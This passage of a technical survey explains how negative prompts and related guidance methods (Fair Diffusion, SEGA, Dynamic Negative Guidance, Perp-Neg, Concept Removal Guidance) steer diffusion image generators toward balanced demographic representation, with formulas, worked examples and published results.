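ITI-GEN learned to associate baldness with gender. With its "bald" tokens, all the bald people it produced were men and all the others were women. When the researchers specified both baldness and gender, it failed to produce bald women. Plain wording combined with negative prompts reliably produced bald women.

Gallo Fernández and colleagues suspected that the reference photographs caused the problem, since most of the bald people in them were men, and tested this idea with eyeglasses. With varied photographs, ITI-GEN handled gender and glasses independently. When everyone with glasses in the photographs was a man and everyone without was a woman, requests for women with glasses produced men. When all the photographs showed men, ITI-GEN again learned about glasses correctly, because glasses were the only consistent difference between the two sets of photographs.

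A text-only method avoids this source of entanglement (a learned link between attributes that makes one change when the other does), but not the links already in the image generator. Even with negative prompts, the researchers sometimes had difficulty producing women with beards. The main prompt, rather than the negative one, probably produced the bald women, since a request for a bald woman doesn't exclude anything.

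Skin tone poses a different problem, because a negative prompt can only push away from something a user can describe. Zhang and colleagues used photographs partly because the six levels of a skin-tone scale are hard to put into words. Gallo Fernández and colleagues agree that ITI-GEN is better suited to such attributes. They also combined the two methods, using learned tokens for age and skin tone and a negative prompt for eyeglasses, and got a divergence close to zero.

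### Image quality in the same experiments

Negative prompts at a scale of 7.5 did not obviously degrade these headshots. In side-by-side comparisons, people preferred the images made with negative prompts to ITI-GEN's 57% of the time. But ITI-GEN scored better on an automatic measure that compares generated faces with a set of real ones. Gallo Fernández and colleagues suggest that those real faces may resemble ITI-GEN's reference photographs, which would give it an unfair advantage.

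Teo and colleagues investigated why ITI-GEN sometimes produced poor images, such as doubled faces, vague cartoons or a dog in place of a person. They switched prompts partway through generation. Images stayed malformed when generation started with the learned tokens and finished with ordinary words, but came out well when the order was reversed. The tokens evidently disrupted the early steps, when the overall layout forms.

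Their own method, FairQueue, therefore uses the neutral prompt for the first 10 of 50 steps and then the learned tokens, which get extra weight to make up for the late start. For smiling, its distance from an even split was 0.069, down from 0.124, and people chose its images over ITI-GEN's 98.7% of the time. FairQueue doesn't use negative conditioning, but it shows that the same change to a prompt can have very different effects depending on its timing.

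### The missing experiment

All of these tests measure whether a model can produce each group on request. They don't show how adding a negative prompt changes the images a neutral prompt produces. In the Amsterdam study, the balance comes from requesting equal numbers of each category, and the negative prompt only helps the model carry out each request.

The neutral prompt in the ITI-GEN reproduction also had almost no gender skew to correct. Without any intervention, "a headshot of a person" had a gender divergence of 0.0007, which corresponds to a split of 108 to 100, though all 208 images fell into the same age class. A direct test would take a skewed prompt such as "a photo of a scientist", add "man" as the negative prompt and count the results over several hundred seeds. The log-odds rule predicts that this would produce far too many women, and the ITI-GEN reproduction neither confirms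 nor contradicts that prediction.

### Pushing away from the ordinary

Another approach is to push away from the model's typical outputs without naming a group. In *Minority-Focused Text-to-Image Generation via Prompt Optimization*, Um and Ye (2024) try to generate "minority samples", which they define as images to which the model assigns a very low probability given the prompt. The definition doesn't mention people or social groups, so "low-likelihood samples" is a clearer name.

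Um and Ye's method, MinorityPrompt, adds one token to the prompt and adjusts it during generation. At every third step, the software estimates the finished image, adds noise to the estimate and removes the noise again using the original prompt. This process tends to preserve common features and remove unusual ones, so the software adjusts the token to increase the difference between the two versions. Um and Ye prove that this difference, summed over noise levels, is related to a standard bound on how improbable the image is.

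The method was compared with a simple negative prompt, "commonly-looking", on 10,000 captions from a standard image collection. The table gives the average log-likelihood in bits per dimension, where lower values mean less probable images.

| Model | No negative prompt | "Commonly-looking" | MinorityPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1.0367 | 1.0339 | 0.8971 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 1.1100 | 1.0769 | 0.9143 |
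| SDXL-Lightning | 0.6082 | 0.6077 | 0.5457 |

The negative prompt achieved only 2% of the full method's reduction on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 17% on version 2.0. The SDXL-Lightning row doesn't test negative prompting, because Um and Ye ran that model at w = 1, where the negative text drops out of the formula. The tiny difference there must have another cause.

The negative prompt also had little effect on how people rated the images. In the supplement to *Minority-Focused Text-to-Image Generation via Prompt Optimization*, 23 participants rated how unusual the images looked on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 2.60 without a negative prompt, 2.68 with one and 4.28 for MinorityPrompt. The full MinorityPrompt method takes about 6.2 seconds per image instead of 1.1.

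The log-odds rule may explain why "commonly-looking" had so little effect. A negative prompt changes an attribute only if it favours that attribute more strongly than the main prompt does. "Man" clearly favours men, but "commonly-looking" probably doesn't favour the typical features of a kitchen or a street any more than a caption describing one does. The failure of "commonly-looking" is therefore weak evidence against negative prompts that name a specific attribute.

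### Unusual images and minority groups

Um and Ye write that MinorityPrompt often counteracts demographic bias. They support this with example images, such as images of older men and women who aren't White, but they don't count how often each group appears.

*KG-FairDiff* (2026) compares negative prompting with its own method, in which a language model rewrites prompts using a database of stereotypes and cultural facts. The comparison uses 100 prompts about 50 occupations, with 10 Stable Diffusion images per prompt and FairFace labels. The measure below is the typical gap between each group's share of the pooled images and an equal share. Negative numbers mean that the gap shrank.

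| Attribute | Change with MinorityPrompt | Change with prompt rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Race | −0.0037 | −0.1396 |
| Gender | +0.0028 | −0.0783 |
| Age | −0.0189 | −0.0745 |

For gender, the measure is the distance from parity, so MinorityPrompt moved the images 0.28 percentage points further from an even split. With roughly 1,000 images, that is well within chance variation. When the measure was calculated separately for each prompt, so that opposite skews couldn't cancel out, race also barely changed (−0.0045) and gender got slightly worse (+0.0072). Age improved a little, which fits the older faces among Um and Ye's examples.

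This is a single test by the developers of a competing method. FairFace detected 395 fewer faces after the rewriting, so part of their own method's improvement may come from which faces it could detect. That doesn't affect the result for MinorityPrompt, where FairFace detected 123 more faces.

It makes sense that there was almost no effect when we convert the likelihoods into bits. Stable Diffusion 1.5 represents a standard image as 16,384 numbers. MinorityPrompt lowered the likelihood by 0.14 bits per number, which makes an image about 2,300 bits less probable. If a prompt gives 90% men, and the pictures of men and women are otherwise equally varied, showing a woman instead of a man makes an image only about 3 bits less probable. A method that searches for improbable images can therefore achieve nearly all of the 2,300-bit drop with strange lighting, cluttered backgrounds and elaborate clothes,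 while still drawing a man every time.

A low-likelihood sample therefore does not necessarily show someone from a minority group. A man in a flooded laboratory is a very improbable image of a scientist, but a woman in a lab coat is a fairly ordinary one, even if the model generates few women. Generating more female scientists requires steering on gender specifically.

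## Suppressing one group while promoting another

The Fair Diffusion method of Friedrich and colleagues picks a gender at random for each image, then steers toward that gender and away from the other. The strength of the steering does not have to be finely balanced, because the proportions depend on how often each gender is picked. Steering that turns almost every man into a woman is a poor setting for a whole batch of images, but it can work well on half of them.

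For each image, the software has to choose which gender to promote and which to suppress. If it pushed every image toward both genders with equal strength, the pushes would cancel out and leave the original skew in place.

### The added term

Fair Diffusion keeps ordinary guidance and adds two pushes. In simplified form, the formula for an image steered toward women is:

guided prediction = e(blank) + w × [e(prompt) − e(blank)] + s × [e("female person") − e(blank)] − s × [e("male person") − e(blank)]

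The last term suppresses one description, and the term before it promotes the other with the same strength, s. Swapping the two descriptions steers the image toward men.

The blank predictions in the two added terms cancel, which leaves s × [e("female person") − e("male person")]. Anything the two descriptions share, such as the presence of a person, largely cancels too. Suppressing "male person" alone would also push the image slightly away from showing a person.

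In the earlier single-position example for "a photo of a scientist", ordinary guidance gave 0.95. Suppose the model's prediction at that position is 0.35 for "male person" and 0.15 for "female person". With s = 4, promoting "female person" while suppressing "male person" adds 4 × (0.15 − 0.35) = −0.80, for a result of 0.15. Swapping the two prompts adds 0.80 instead, for a result of 1.75.

The cancellation also makes the method easier to adapt to models that don't compute a blank prediction, such as FLUX.1. *Strike a POSE* (2026), a study of gender bias in image generators, ran Fair Diffusion on FLUX.1 by measuring each description's prediction against the main prompt's instead of a blank one. This change doesn't affect a pair of equal strength, because the reference prediction cancels out in both cases.

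### Confining the edit to part of the image

Friedrich and colleagues apply the push with Semantic Guidance, or SEGA, an editing technique that Brack, Friedrich and colleagues (2023) describe in *SEGA*. At each step, the software does the following for each description:

1. It subtracts the blank prediction from the description's prediction, and reverses the sign if the description is to be suppressed.
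2. It ranks all positions in the result by absolute size, keeps the largest and sets the rest to zero.
3. It multiplies the remaining values by the edit strength and adds them to the ordinary guided prediction.

*Strike a POSE* lists the published settings as an edit strength of 4 and a threshold that keeps the top 5% of positions. For a standard Stable Diffusion 1.5 image, this threshold keeps about 820 of the 16,384 numbers. The largest differences tend to occur where the described feature belongs, so nobody has to mark a region by hand. When Brack and colleagues added "glasses" to a portrait of a young man, the selected positions clustered around the eyes.

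The threshold limits how much of the picture changes, but it can't separate gender from things the model associates with gender. If the model strongly associates "male person" with a tie, the selected positions may include the tie. The software also applies the threshold to each description separately, so the cancellation in the formula is only approximate in practice.

SEGA also has a warm-up period (10 of 50 steps in the published settings) that delays the push until the main prompt has established the layout. An optional momentum term carries part of the earlier pushes into later steps. With a pair of descriptions, each step needs four noise predictions instead of two.

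Brack and colleagues tested SEGA on 250 portraits generated from the prompt "an image of the face of a random person". For gender, they removed "male" and added "female" at the same time. Three people judged each image. A majority agreed on a label for 99.2% of the 241 images tested, and the edit succeeded in all of those. Across ten attributes, adding a feature worked 95% of the time and removing one 92%. Suppressing beards, baldness or grey hair usually reduced the feature but left some of it in about 10% of images.

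In a few example images comparing SEGA with negative prompts, the negative prompts often changed the whole picture. In a larger comparison with the method of Liu and colleagues, people judged SEGA's result closer to the original image in 83% of pairs, against 13% for the older method. Keeping the rest of the picture the same is useful for correcting bias, because a user who asked for a firefighter at a fire should still get that scene.

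### Which prompts receive the push

Fair Diffusion's design includes a lookup table of concepts that the model is known to skew, such as "firefighter", each with its own steering instruction. When a prompt contains one of these concepts, the software applies that instruction without changing the user's text. Anyone who runs the model can write the table. The table would also need a rule for prompts such as "a male firefighter", where the user has already chosen a gender.

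Friedrich and colleagues steered every image in their experiments, regardless of what the model would have generated without steering, so they did not test how well such a table picks out the right prompts.

A language model can replace the table. *Training-Free Bias Mitigation by LLM-Assisted Bias Detection and Latent Variable Guidance* (Sakurai, Koyama and Sato, 2025) presents FairT2I, a system that uses a language model to identify which attributes a prompt leaves open. For "a headshot of a psychologist", the model listed nine categories, including gender, race, facial hair and background. Users can edit the list and set the weight of each option. FairT2I then draws an option at random and writes it into the prompt instead of steering with an added term.

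### From probability to proportions

In Fair Diffusion, the user controls the proportion of each group by setting the probability of steering an image toward that group, for example 50/50 or 70/30. The final proportions match these probabilities only if the steering succeeds every time.

A one-way push shows the problem most simply. Suppose a prompt gives 10% women, and a push toward women converts 80% of the images that would otherwise have shown men. If the software applies the push to a fraction q of all images, the result is:

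share of women = 10% + q × 80% × 90%

Setting the share of women to 50% gives q = 40 / 72, or about 56%. If the true conversion rate is only 60%, pushing the same 56% of images gives 10% + 0.556 × 60% × 90%, or 40% women, which is 10 points short. Parity would require pushing 74% of the images. If the push converted fewer than 44% of the men, even pushing every image would not reach parity.

A developer can easily measure the conversion rate by generating 100 images without the push, regenerating them from the same seeds with the push, and counting how many of the men became women. If 72 of 90 men change, the estimated rate is 80%, give or take about 8 points. In this example, each point of error in the rate moves the final share by half a point, so the share is uncertain by about 4 points.

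Fair Diffusion pushes every image in one direction or the other, so some images that would have shown women get a push toward men. If both directions succeed at the same rate c, and a failed push leaves the person's gender unchanged, then:

final share = (1 − c) × starting share + c × probability of choosing that group

If the starting share of women is 10%, the conversion rate is 80% and the switch chooses women 50% of the time, the result is 2% + 40% = 42% women. Choosing women 60% of the time would bring the share to 50%. The two-way switch has an advantage over a one-way push when the conversion rate is close to 100%. The starting share then hardly matters, so the same 50% setting works for every occupation, while a one-way push needs a different fraction for each.

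### Reducing chance variation

*FairGen* points out that random draws also make the share vary. Even if every image showed the group it was pushed toward, a set of 10 images would be 12 percentage points from parity on average.

The simplest remedy for a batch is to fix the number of pushes in each direction and shuffle their order. In the one-way example, pushing exactly 56 of 100 images, rather than deciding at random whether to push each one, reduces the margin of error from about 10 points to about 7.

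A service that generates one image at a time can keep running totals of the demographic groups it has shown. FairGen clusters prompts with similar meanings and records each demographic group's share of the past images for each cluster. If most of the programmers so far have been men, it steers the next image toward a woman. The totals should record who appears in the finished images, not just which group the software steered toward, because otherwise failed attempts go unnoticed. The researchers acknowledge that storing numerical representations of users' prompts raises privacy concerns.

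### The original experiment

Friedrich and colleagues tested Fair Diffusion on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the prompt "A photo of the face of a …". They generated 250 images for each of more than 150 occupations, then regenerated them from the same seeds, switching between "female person" and "male person" with 50% probability. They labelled the results with FairFace.

In the model's training images, 64 of the occupations leaned female and 86 leaned male. Steering moved the median share of women in both groups from outside the 46–54% band to inside it. It did the same for the share of women in all six occupations plotted individually, including firefighter, coach and designer.

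This result is strong because, by the formula above, an occupation that started at 10% women would need a conversion rate of at least 90% to reach 46%. But a median can fall inside the band while many occupations remain outside it, and the researchers report that some variation remained. "Dishwasher" was an outlier because the word is ambiguous, and gender steering has little to change when the picture shows an appliance instead of a person.

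The journal version, *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2024), reports the same main experiment and adds three more generators: Stable Diffusion 2.1, DeepFloyd IF (which works directly on pixels) and Paella (which builds images from discrete tokens). Fair Diffusion reduced the gender skew in all three. The paper also adds a test with three age groups.

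### Why the choice of descriptions matters

The appendix compares the original pair with four alternatives. The table shows the version that steers toward women.

| Suppressed text | Promoted text | Both medians within 46–54%? |
|---|---|---|
| "male person" | "female person" | Yes |
| None | "female person" | No |
| "male person, female person" | "female person" | No |
| "gender" | "female gender" | No |
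| "female person, male person, non-binary person" | "female person" | No |

All four alternatives still gave more balanced results than no steering. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the longer suppressed texts counteract the promoted text because they also contain "female person". They also think Stable Diffusion interprets the words "gender" and "non-binary" poorly. None of these instructions promotes "non-binary person", so the comparison doesn't show whether the model could depict non-binary people when prompted to.

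The second row is the best direct evidence for pairing, since promotion alone did worse than promotion plus suppression. But the pair also makes two adjustments, and the researchers deliberately used fairly weak settings, so stronger promotion alone might have done as well. They didn't test suppression alone, so the main reason to add promotion to it is the earlier point that moving away from "man" need not mean moving toward "woman".

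### Later tests found smaller gains

Two other teams ran Fair Diffusion as a comparison for their own methods. *FairGen* used more complex prompts, such as "A computer programmer works hard in office", and 10 images per prompt. Lower scores are better.

| Model and attribute | No steering | Fair Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2, gender | 0.734 | 0.714 |
| Stable Diffusion 2, race | 0.500 | 0.364 |
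| Stable Diffusion 2, age | 0.894 | 0.729 |
| SDXL, gender | 0.730 | 0.452 |
| SDXL, race | 0.718 | 0.334 |
| SDXL, age | 0.829 | 0.675 |

The paper defines this score as the average gap between a group's share and its 50% target. A gap from 50% can't exceed 0.5, so the reported scores don't match the definition and are useful only for rough comparison. They suggest that Fair Diffusion barely changed gender bias in Stable Diffusion 2 but reduced it considerably in SDXL. The paper reports a 34.5% reduction in gender bias on simple occupation prompts, compared with 2.7% on complex ones. The face takes up less of the picture in a busy scene, which may make it harder to change the person's gender by pushing on 5% of positions.

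Sakurai and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5, FairFace-based labels and the prompt "A headshot of …", all close to the original experiment, so prompt complexity can't explain the second set of results. Across 50 occupations with 200 images each, gender representation was 14.5 percentage points from parity without steering and 14.7 with Fair Diffusion (converted from their scores). Fair Diffusion improved the score for race from 0.391 to 0.314.

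The method was also used to try to match US workforce shares for five occupations. The gender gap fell from 27 points to 8 for doctors and from 26 to 14 for CEOs, but hardly changed for nurses (13 to 12) or housekeepers (10 to 11). This may be because the method turned men into women more reliably than women into men. If so, the two directions need separate conversion rates, and a 50% switch would not give equal shares.

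Both teams had an interest in their own method doing better, and they may have used different edit settings. Friedrich and colleagues say that stronger settings enforce the change more reliably but alter more of the image. Fair Diffusion can apparently come close to parity on close-up faces with well-chosen settings, but the conversion rate may not be the same for another model or type of prompt.

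### Attributes with more than two groups

Pairing matters most when an attribute has several groups. Suppose a prompt gives 70% White, 15% Asian, 10% Black and 5% Indian people, and the target is 25% each. Suppressing "White person" may change 80% of the White people to other groups, but it doesn't specify which ones. If the model replaces them in proportion to the other groups' existing shares, those groups remain as unequal relative to one another as before. Fair Diffusion would instead choose one of the four groups at random for each image and promote it while suppressing the other three. The table assumes that each method succeeds 80% of the time.

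| Group | Starting share | Suppressing "White person" | Promoting a randomly chosen group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 70% | 14% | 34% |
| Asian | 15% | 43% | 23% |
| Black | 10% | 29% | 22% |
| Indian | 5% | 14% | 21% |

Suppression alone replaces a White majority with a large Asian plurality. Adding promotion brings every group within 9 points of the target, and a higher conversion rate would bring them closer.

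In the journal version's age test, FairFace sorted people into three groups: 0–19, 20–39, and 40 or older. Without steering, Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew mostly people aged 20–39. To steer each image, the software chose one group at random with equal probability, promoted its description and suppressed the other two. Each group's share was then within 4 percentage points of one third.

The descriptions did not match the age brackets neatly. The researchers used "middle-aged person" for the 20–39 group, although most people would apply that phrase to someone over 40. Because the results depend on the age the model draws and the classifier detects, anyone using this method should test the wording instead of relying on its dictionary meaning. The target was also odd for pictures of occupations, since it required about a third of dentists and firefighters to look younger than 20.

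Steering several attributes at once is harder. When Brack and colleagues combined four edits on the same face, all four succeeded in 91% of images for one combination and 76% for another. In FairGen's test of gender, race and age together on Stable Diffusion 2, Fair Diffusion improved the score only from 0.709 to 0.682, where lower is better.

Someone also has to decide which groups to include, and a group missing from the list won't be promoted. Sakurai and colleagues found that FairT2I produced fewer Southeast Asian and Indian people than other groups, partly because the language model hadn't listed either as a racial category. Of 25 people given the same listing task, only 3 mentioned "Indian" and none mentioned "Southeast Asian".

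## Deciding how hard and when to push

A push of constant strength acts on every image at every step, even when the unwanted attribute is absent. It also tends to have the least effect on the images that need it most.

Partway through generation, an image prompted by "a photo of a scientist" could still turn out to show a man or a woman. An ideal network's prediction for that prompt is then an average of its predictions for "a male scientist" and "a female scientist", weighted by how likely each outcome is. The push away from "a male scientist" comes from the difference between the prediction for the prompt and the prediction for "a male scientist". These are nearly identical when the image will almost certainly show a man, so the push is very weak, but they differ a lot when the image is already turning into a woman, which makes the push strong.

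Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, describe this flaw and derive a strength that changes with the image.

### Deriving the variable strength

The method, Dynamic Negative Guidance, starts from the distribution of images the model would normally produce. It weights each image x by the probability that the image does not show the unwanted content:

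target(x) ∝ p(x) × (1 − p(unwanted | x))

A constant push of strength s corresponds to dividing p(x) by p(unwanted | x)^s, so there is no upper limit on the extra weight an image can get. With s = 1, an image with a 0.1% chance of showing the unwanted content gets ten times the extra weight of one with a 1% chance, although both are acceptable.

Three steps turn the new target into a formula for steering:

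1. Take the logarithm, which gives log p(x) + log(1 − p), where p is short for p(unwanted | x).
2. Find how this changes as the image changes. By the chain rule, the slope of log(1 − p) is −p / (1 − p) times the slope of log p.
3. Apply Bayes' rule. The slope of log p is the difference between the slopes for unwanted images and for all images, and the network supplies this difference as two noise predictions.

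The result is a separate push with an extra multiplier:

guided prediction = e(base) − s × [p / (1 − p)] × [e(unwanted) − e(base)]

Here e(base) is the prediction without the push. The multiplier is 0.11 when p is 0.1, 1 when p is 0.5 and 9 when p is 0.9.

Suppose the prediction at one position is 0.32 for "a male scientist" and 0.12 for "a female scientist", and s is 1. The second column below shows the push under a constant strength, and the last column shows the push under Dynamic Negative Guidance.

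| Probability of a man | e(male scientist) − e(scientist) | Multiplier | Adjusted push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 9 | 0.18 |

The constant push is nine times stronger on the image that will probably show a woman anyway, but the multiplier reverses this. Subtracting the adjusted push leaves 0.12 in all three rows, which is the prediction for "a female scientist".

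### Tracking the probability

The software can't observe p directly, so it keeps a running estimate, starting from a value the user supplies. At each step, the two noise predictions give two forecasts of the next, slightly cleaner image, one that assumes the unwanted content is present and one that doesn't. The estimate rises if the actual next image is closer to the first forecast and falls otherwise. The new estimate sets the multiplier for the next step.

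Koulischer and colleagues add three adjustments. A factor called the temperature, usually about 0.2, scales down each update to reduce random fluctuations. A small offset raises the estimate, because the evidence against the unwanted content tends to be much stronger than the evidence for it. The software also keeps the estimate, p, between a minimum and a maximum, because each update multiplies p by a number and could otherwise push it above 1.

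### What the tests found

The first test was to avoid one of several peaks in a one-dimensional distribution whose exact probabilities are known. With the exact value of p, Dynamic Negative Guidance gave the same result as steering toward the remaining peaks, while a constant push failed completely to reproduce the target. In a separate check on 100,000 unsteered points, the running estimate followed the exact probability well. Koulischer and colleagues caution that a constant push may not fail as severely on images.

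They then tested removing one class at a time from two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object), using four classes from each. They measured how often the unwanted class still appeared, how evenly the other nine were represented, and the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a statistical distance between two sets of images, calculated each time with 10,240 generated images. When few unwanted images remained, Dynamic Negative Guidance did better on evenness and FID than both a constant push and Safe Latent Diffusion, an earlier method with a variable push. The results are published as curves, so there is no single figure for the improvement. Safe Latent Diffusion had a better FID when removal was partial, with airplanes still making up about 3% of the images, down from 10%.

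In one MNIST example, removing zeros left too many 1s and 7s, which look least like 0, and too few digits that resemble 0, such as 2 and 5. Suppressing one skin tone or age group could likewise make neighboring ones less common.

The Stable Diffusion test used only five prompts, each of which tends to produce an object it doesn't mention, such as eggs in a British breakfast. Each prompt had a related negative text ("egg, sausage") and an unrelated one ("the view of a skyline"). A good method should change the picture when the text is related and leave it alone when it isn't. The score was the difference between the two cases in CLIP similarity to the unsteered image. Dynamic Negative Guidance averaged 0.052 and a constant push 0.007, so the constant push altered the pictures almost as much with unrelated text as with related text. The supposedly unrelated text "kids playing football" once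 removed all the people from a medieval feast, so using "man" as a negative prompt might also remove people altogether.

These results support the claim that the push can switch off automatically. They provide less evidence about removal, because nobody checked whether the objects were gone and the researchers chose separate settings for each prompt.

### Applying it to a dominant group

Dynamic Negative Guidance assumes that the unwanted content is rare at the outset. For CIFAR-10 and Stable Diffusion, Koulischer and colleagues set the starting probability to 1%, which keeps the push close to zero until the content begins to appear. But a dominant group is common from the start. If 90% of a prompt's images show men, the accurate starting probability is 90%, and the multiplier on the push starts at 9, about 900 times higher than it would at 1%. The push is then active from the first step,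 before the image contains a recognizable person.

Setting the starting value falsely low doesn't solve this. When 90% of images show men, even conclusive evidence that an image shows a man can multiply the estimate by only 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11. Unless the offset raised it further, an estimate that started at 1% would therefore peak at about 1.1%, and the push would have almost no effect.

The target also removes the group altogether. An image that clearly shows a man has p close to 1, so its weight is close to zero. Lowering s doesn't change this in principle, since zero raised to any positive power is still zero. An exact version applied to every image would turn a set that is 90% men into one that is 100% women. Parity still requires applying the push to only some of the images, about 44% by the earlier mixing calculation if every push succeeded.

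### Pushing at right angles to the main prompt

Armandpour, Sadeghian and colleagues (2023), in *Re-imagine the Negative Prompt Algorithm*, propose a method called Perp-Neg for negative texts that overlap with the main prompt, as "a photo of a male scientist" does. It splits the negative direction, e(negative) − e(blank), into a part that lies along the main prompt's direction, e(prompt) − e(blank), and a part at right angles to it. Only the second part is subtracted:

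right-angle part = N − [(M · N) / (M · M)] × M

M is the main direction, N is the negative direction, and the dot means multiplying the two arrays position by position and adding the results.

For example, suppose each direction has two numbers, the first representing "laboratory" and the second "man". The main prompt's direction is (0.08, 0.06), since the model associates scientists with men, and the direction for "a male scientist" is (0.08, 0.11). The guidance scale and the push strength are both 7.5.

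| Method | Laboratory | Man |
|---|---|---|
| No push | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary push | 0 | −0.38 |
| Perp-Neg | 0.78 | 0.21 |

The ordinary push reverses the bias toward men but removes the laboratory. Perp-Neg keeps the laboratory but only halves the bias, because part of the model's association between scientists and men lies along the direction that the method protects. Cancelling the bias with Perp-Neg would require a push strength of about 14. Perp-Neg should therefore damage the scene less than an ordinary push, but it may need a higher strength to change the depicted gender.

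The published test was about camera angles. Stable Diffusion tends to draw animals from the front even when the prompt asks for another view, much as it tends to draw scientists as men. Armandpour and colleagues generated pandas, lions and peacocks from 50 seeds per prompt, used the unwanted views as negative prompts, and counted the realistic images that showed the requested view.

| Requested view | No negative prompt | Ordinary push | Perp-Neg |
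|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 42.0% | 12.7% | 73.1% |
| Back | 14.6% | 2.0% | 40.4% |

Ordinary negative conditioning gave worse results than none, often because it distorted the animal or left it out of the image. Armandpour and colleagues suggest describing a model's bias in the negative prompt, but they didn't test this on groups of people.

*Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2026) adapts the right-angle idea to newer models, including FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, by applying it inside the layers that connect text to image patches instead of to the final noise prediction. The paper's benchmark has 200 cases in which a model keeps adding something the prompt didn't mention, including typical features of an occupation. In a human evaluation, the method beat the next best by 18.78% in preference scores. But the benchmark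 measures whether the unwanted feature is absent, which is a different goal from making it appear in half the images.

### Waiting for the attribute to form

The timing of a push can matter as much as its strength. Ban and colleagues tracked which parts of the image each word influenced in Stable Diffusion 2, using 30 steps. In one example, the influence of the word "glasses" in the main prompt was concentrated on the woman's face within the first four steps. When "glasses" was used as a negative prompt, its influence didn't reach the face until step 8. The two predictions come from the same noisy image but don't exchange information, so the negative text has nothing to act on until the main prompt has produced a face. Across ten pairs of prompts, the influence of negative nouns peaked at about step 5, and that of adjectives levelled off at about step 10.

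Applying a negative prompt too early can create the unwanted object. In one example from Ban and colleagues, the picture generated without a negative prompt had no glasses, but glasses appeared when "glasses" was the negative prompt for the first three steps only. They explain that subtracting a shape from a plain background leaves a trace of that shape. Successive noise predictions are very similar, so once the negative prompt is removed, later steps can turn the trace into an object.

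Starting the push too late also fails, because the object's form was fixed after about step 11 and the push no longer removed it. Removing an object took about 10 steps when the push began at step 1 and about 4 when it began at step 6.

Ban and colleagues therefore recommend pushing only from step 5 to step 15. They tested this on 1,000 prompts from each of six caption collections, with five seeds per prompt, and used GPT-4V, a model that can interpret images, to check whether the object was gone. This window removed the object in 54% of cases, compared with 63% for a push at every step. (The caption of their table swaps these figures, but the ratio reported beside them and the discussion fit only this reading.) But the window kept the rest of the picture closer to the original in 83% of comparisons.

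These tests covered objects and adjectives such as "rusty", not demographic groups. Gender describes a person, who has to appear in the image first, so it may behave more like an adjective than an object. Starting points between steps 5 and 10 of 30 are therefore worth testing. SEGA's published delay of 10 out of 50 steps is proportionally within the same range.

The delay also conflicts with Dynamic Negative Guidance, which pushes hard from the start when the negative prompt names a dominant group. One compromise is to track the probability from the first step but start pushing only at step 5 or later. Another option is to inspect the image itself. *Dynamic VLM-Guided Negative Prompting for Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a vision-language model to examine a prediction of the finished picture at a few steps and write a negative prompt for any unwanted content it finds. The same check could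 trigger a push against "man" only when a man is starting to appear.

### When the probability estimate is unreliable

Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, criticize the p / (1 − p) multiplier because it becomes extremely sensitive as p approaches 1. The multiplier is 9 when p is 0.90, 19 at 0.95 and 99 at 0.99. This would be harmless if predictions were perfect, because the difference being multiplied would shrink as the multiplier grew, as in the scientist example. But real predictions contain errors, and a multiplier of 99 enlarges those too. This matters more for a dominant group, because its estimated p starts near 1.

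Choi and colleagues often had the opposite problem in their tests, which mainly involved blocking nudity. "Not nudity" covers so many kinds of picture that the estimate stayed well below 1 and the push had little effect. Raising the temperature strengthened the push but could leave harmless images blurred or oversaturated. Limiting the multiplier reduced this damage but let more unsafe images through.

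Their alternative, also called Concept Removal Guidance, replaces the probability with a score for how strongly the unwanted content is present. At each step, it compares two squared distances:

presence = |e(prompt) − e(blank)|² − |e(prompt) − e(unwanted)|²

The score is positive when the prompt's prediction is closer to the unwanted content than to the blank prompt. The earlier invented predictions (0.30 for the scientist prompt, 0.20 for the blank prompt and 0.35 for "man") give a score of 0.0100 − 0.0025 = 0.0075. The full method adds up weighted scores from earlier steps and gives extra weight to the current prediction of the finished image.

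The software acts only when the total exceeds a chosen threshold. It calculates the smallest change that would bring the total down to the threshold, then multiplies that change by a fixed factor, which is 1.8 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. For a given pair of predictions, the change grows in proportion to the excess, so it doesn't rise sharply near a limit, as p / (1 − p) does when p approaches 1.

The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.4. P4D and MMA-Diff are collections of prompts designed to get past safety measures. FID here measures how much the images generated for 1,000 harmless captions differ from the unsteered model's images, so lower is better.

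| Method | Unsafe images, P4D | Unsafe images, MMA-Diff | FID, harmless captions | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 85.4% | 94.9% | – | 3.20 |
| Constant push | 33.8% | 45.3% | 51.74 | 3.20 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance | 22.5% | 13.9% | 55.97 | 4.82 |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 2.6% | 16.4% | 36.05 | 4.80 |

Dynamic Negative Guidance altered harmless images slightly more than a constant push did, although it is supposed to switch off for them. The comparison may be unfair, because Choi and colleagues changed part of the method's formula and used a temperature of 1.5, several times the value its developers recommend. The advantage in FID also disappeared on Stable Diffusion 3, where the three methods scored between 34 and 36.

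The threshold sweep is probably the most useful result for demographic steering. Raising the threshold from 0 to 45 lowered the FID on harmless captions from 52.05 to 31.16 but increased unsafe images on MMA-Diff from 7.9% to 21.4%. The threshold controls how readily the method intervenes, so a developer could use it to avoid changing images that already show a woman. It doesn't set the proportion of images that show each group, and Choi and colleagues say that their method does not address biases and stereotypes inherited from training data.

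### A tuning procedure

Replacing a strength with a threshold doesn't remove the need for tuning. *Learned End-to-End Guidance Schedules for Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that limits on each guidance step are as delicate to set as the guidance scale itself, and proposes learning the strength for each step instead. Without such training, a developer can tune a push by hand:

1. Fix the prompt wording, the number of steps and the main guidance scale. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) gives a formula for the main scale that reproduces the hand-picked values of eleven models, but it matches the overall variation in the data, not group shares. Use the separate form of the push.
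2. Choose at least 100 seeds for tuning and a different set for the final check. Results vary with the seed, as Desai and Vasconcelos showed, so a handful of good examples proves little.
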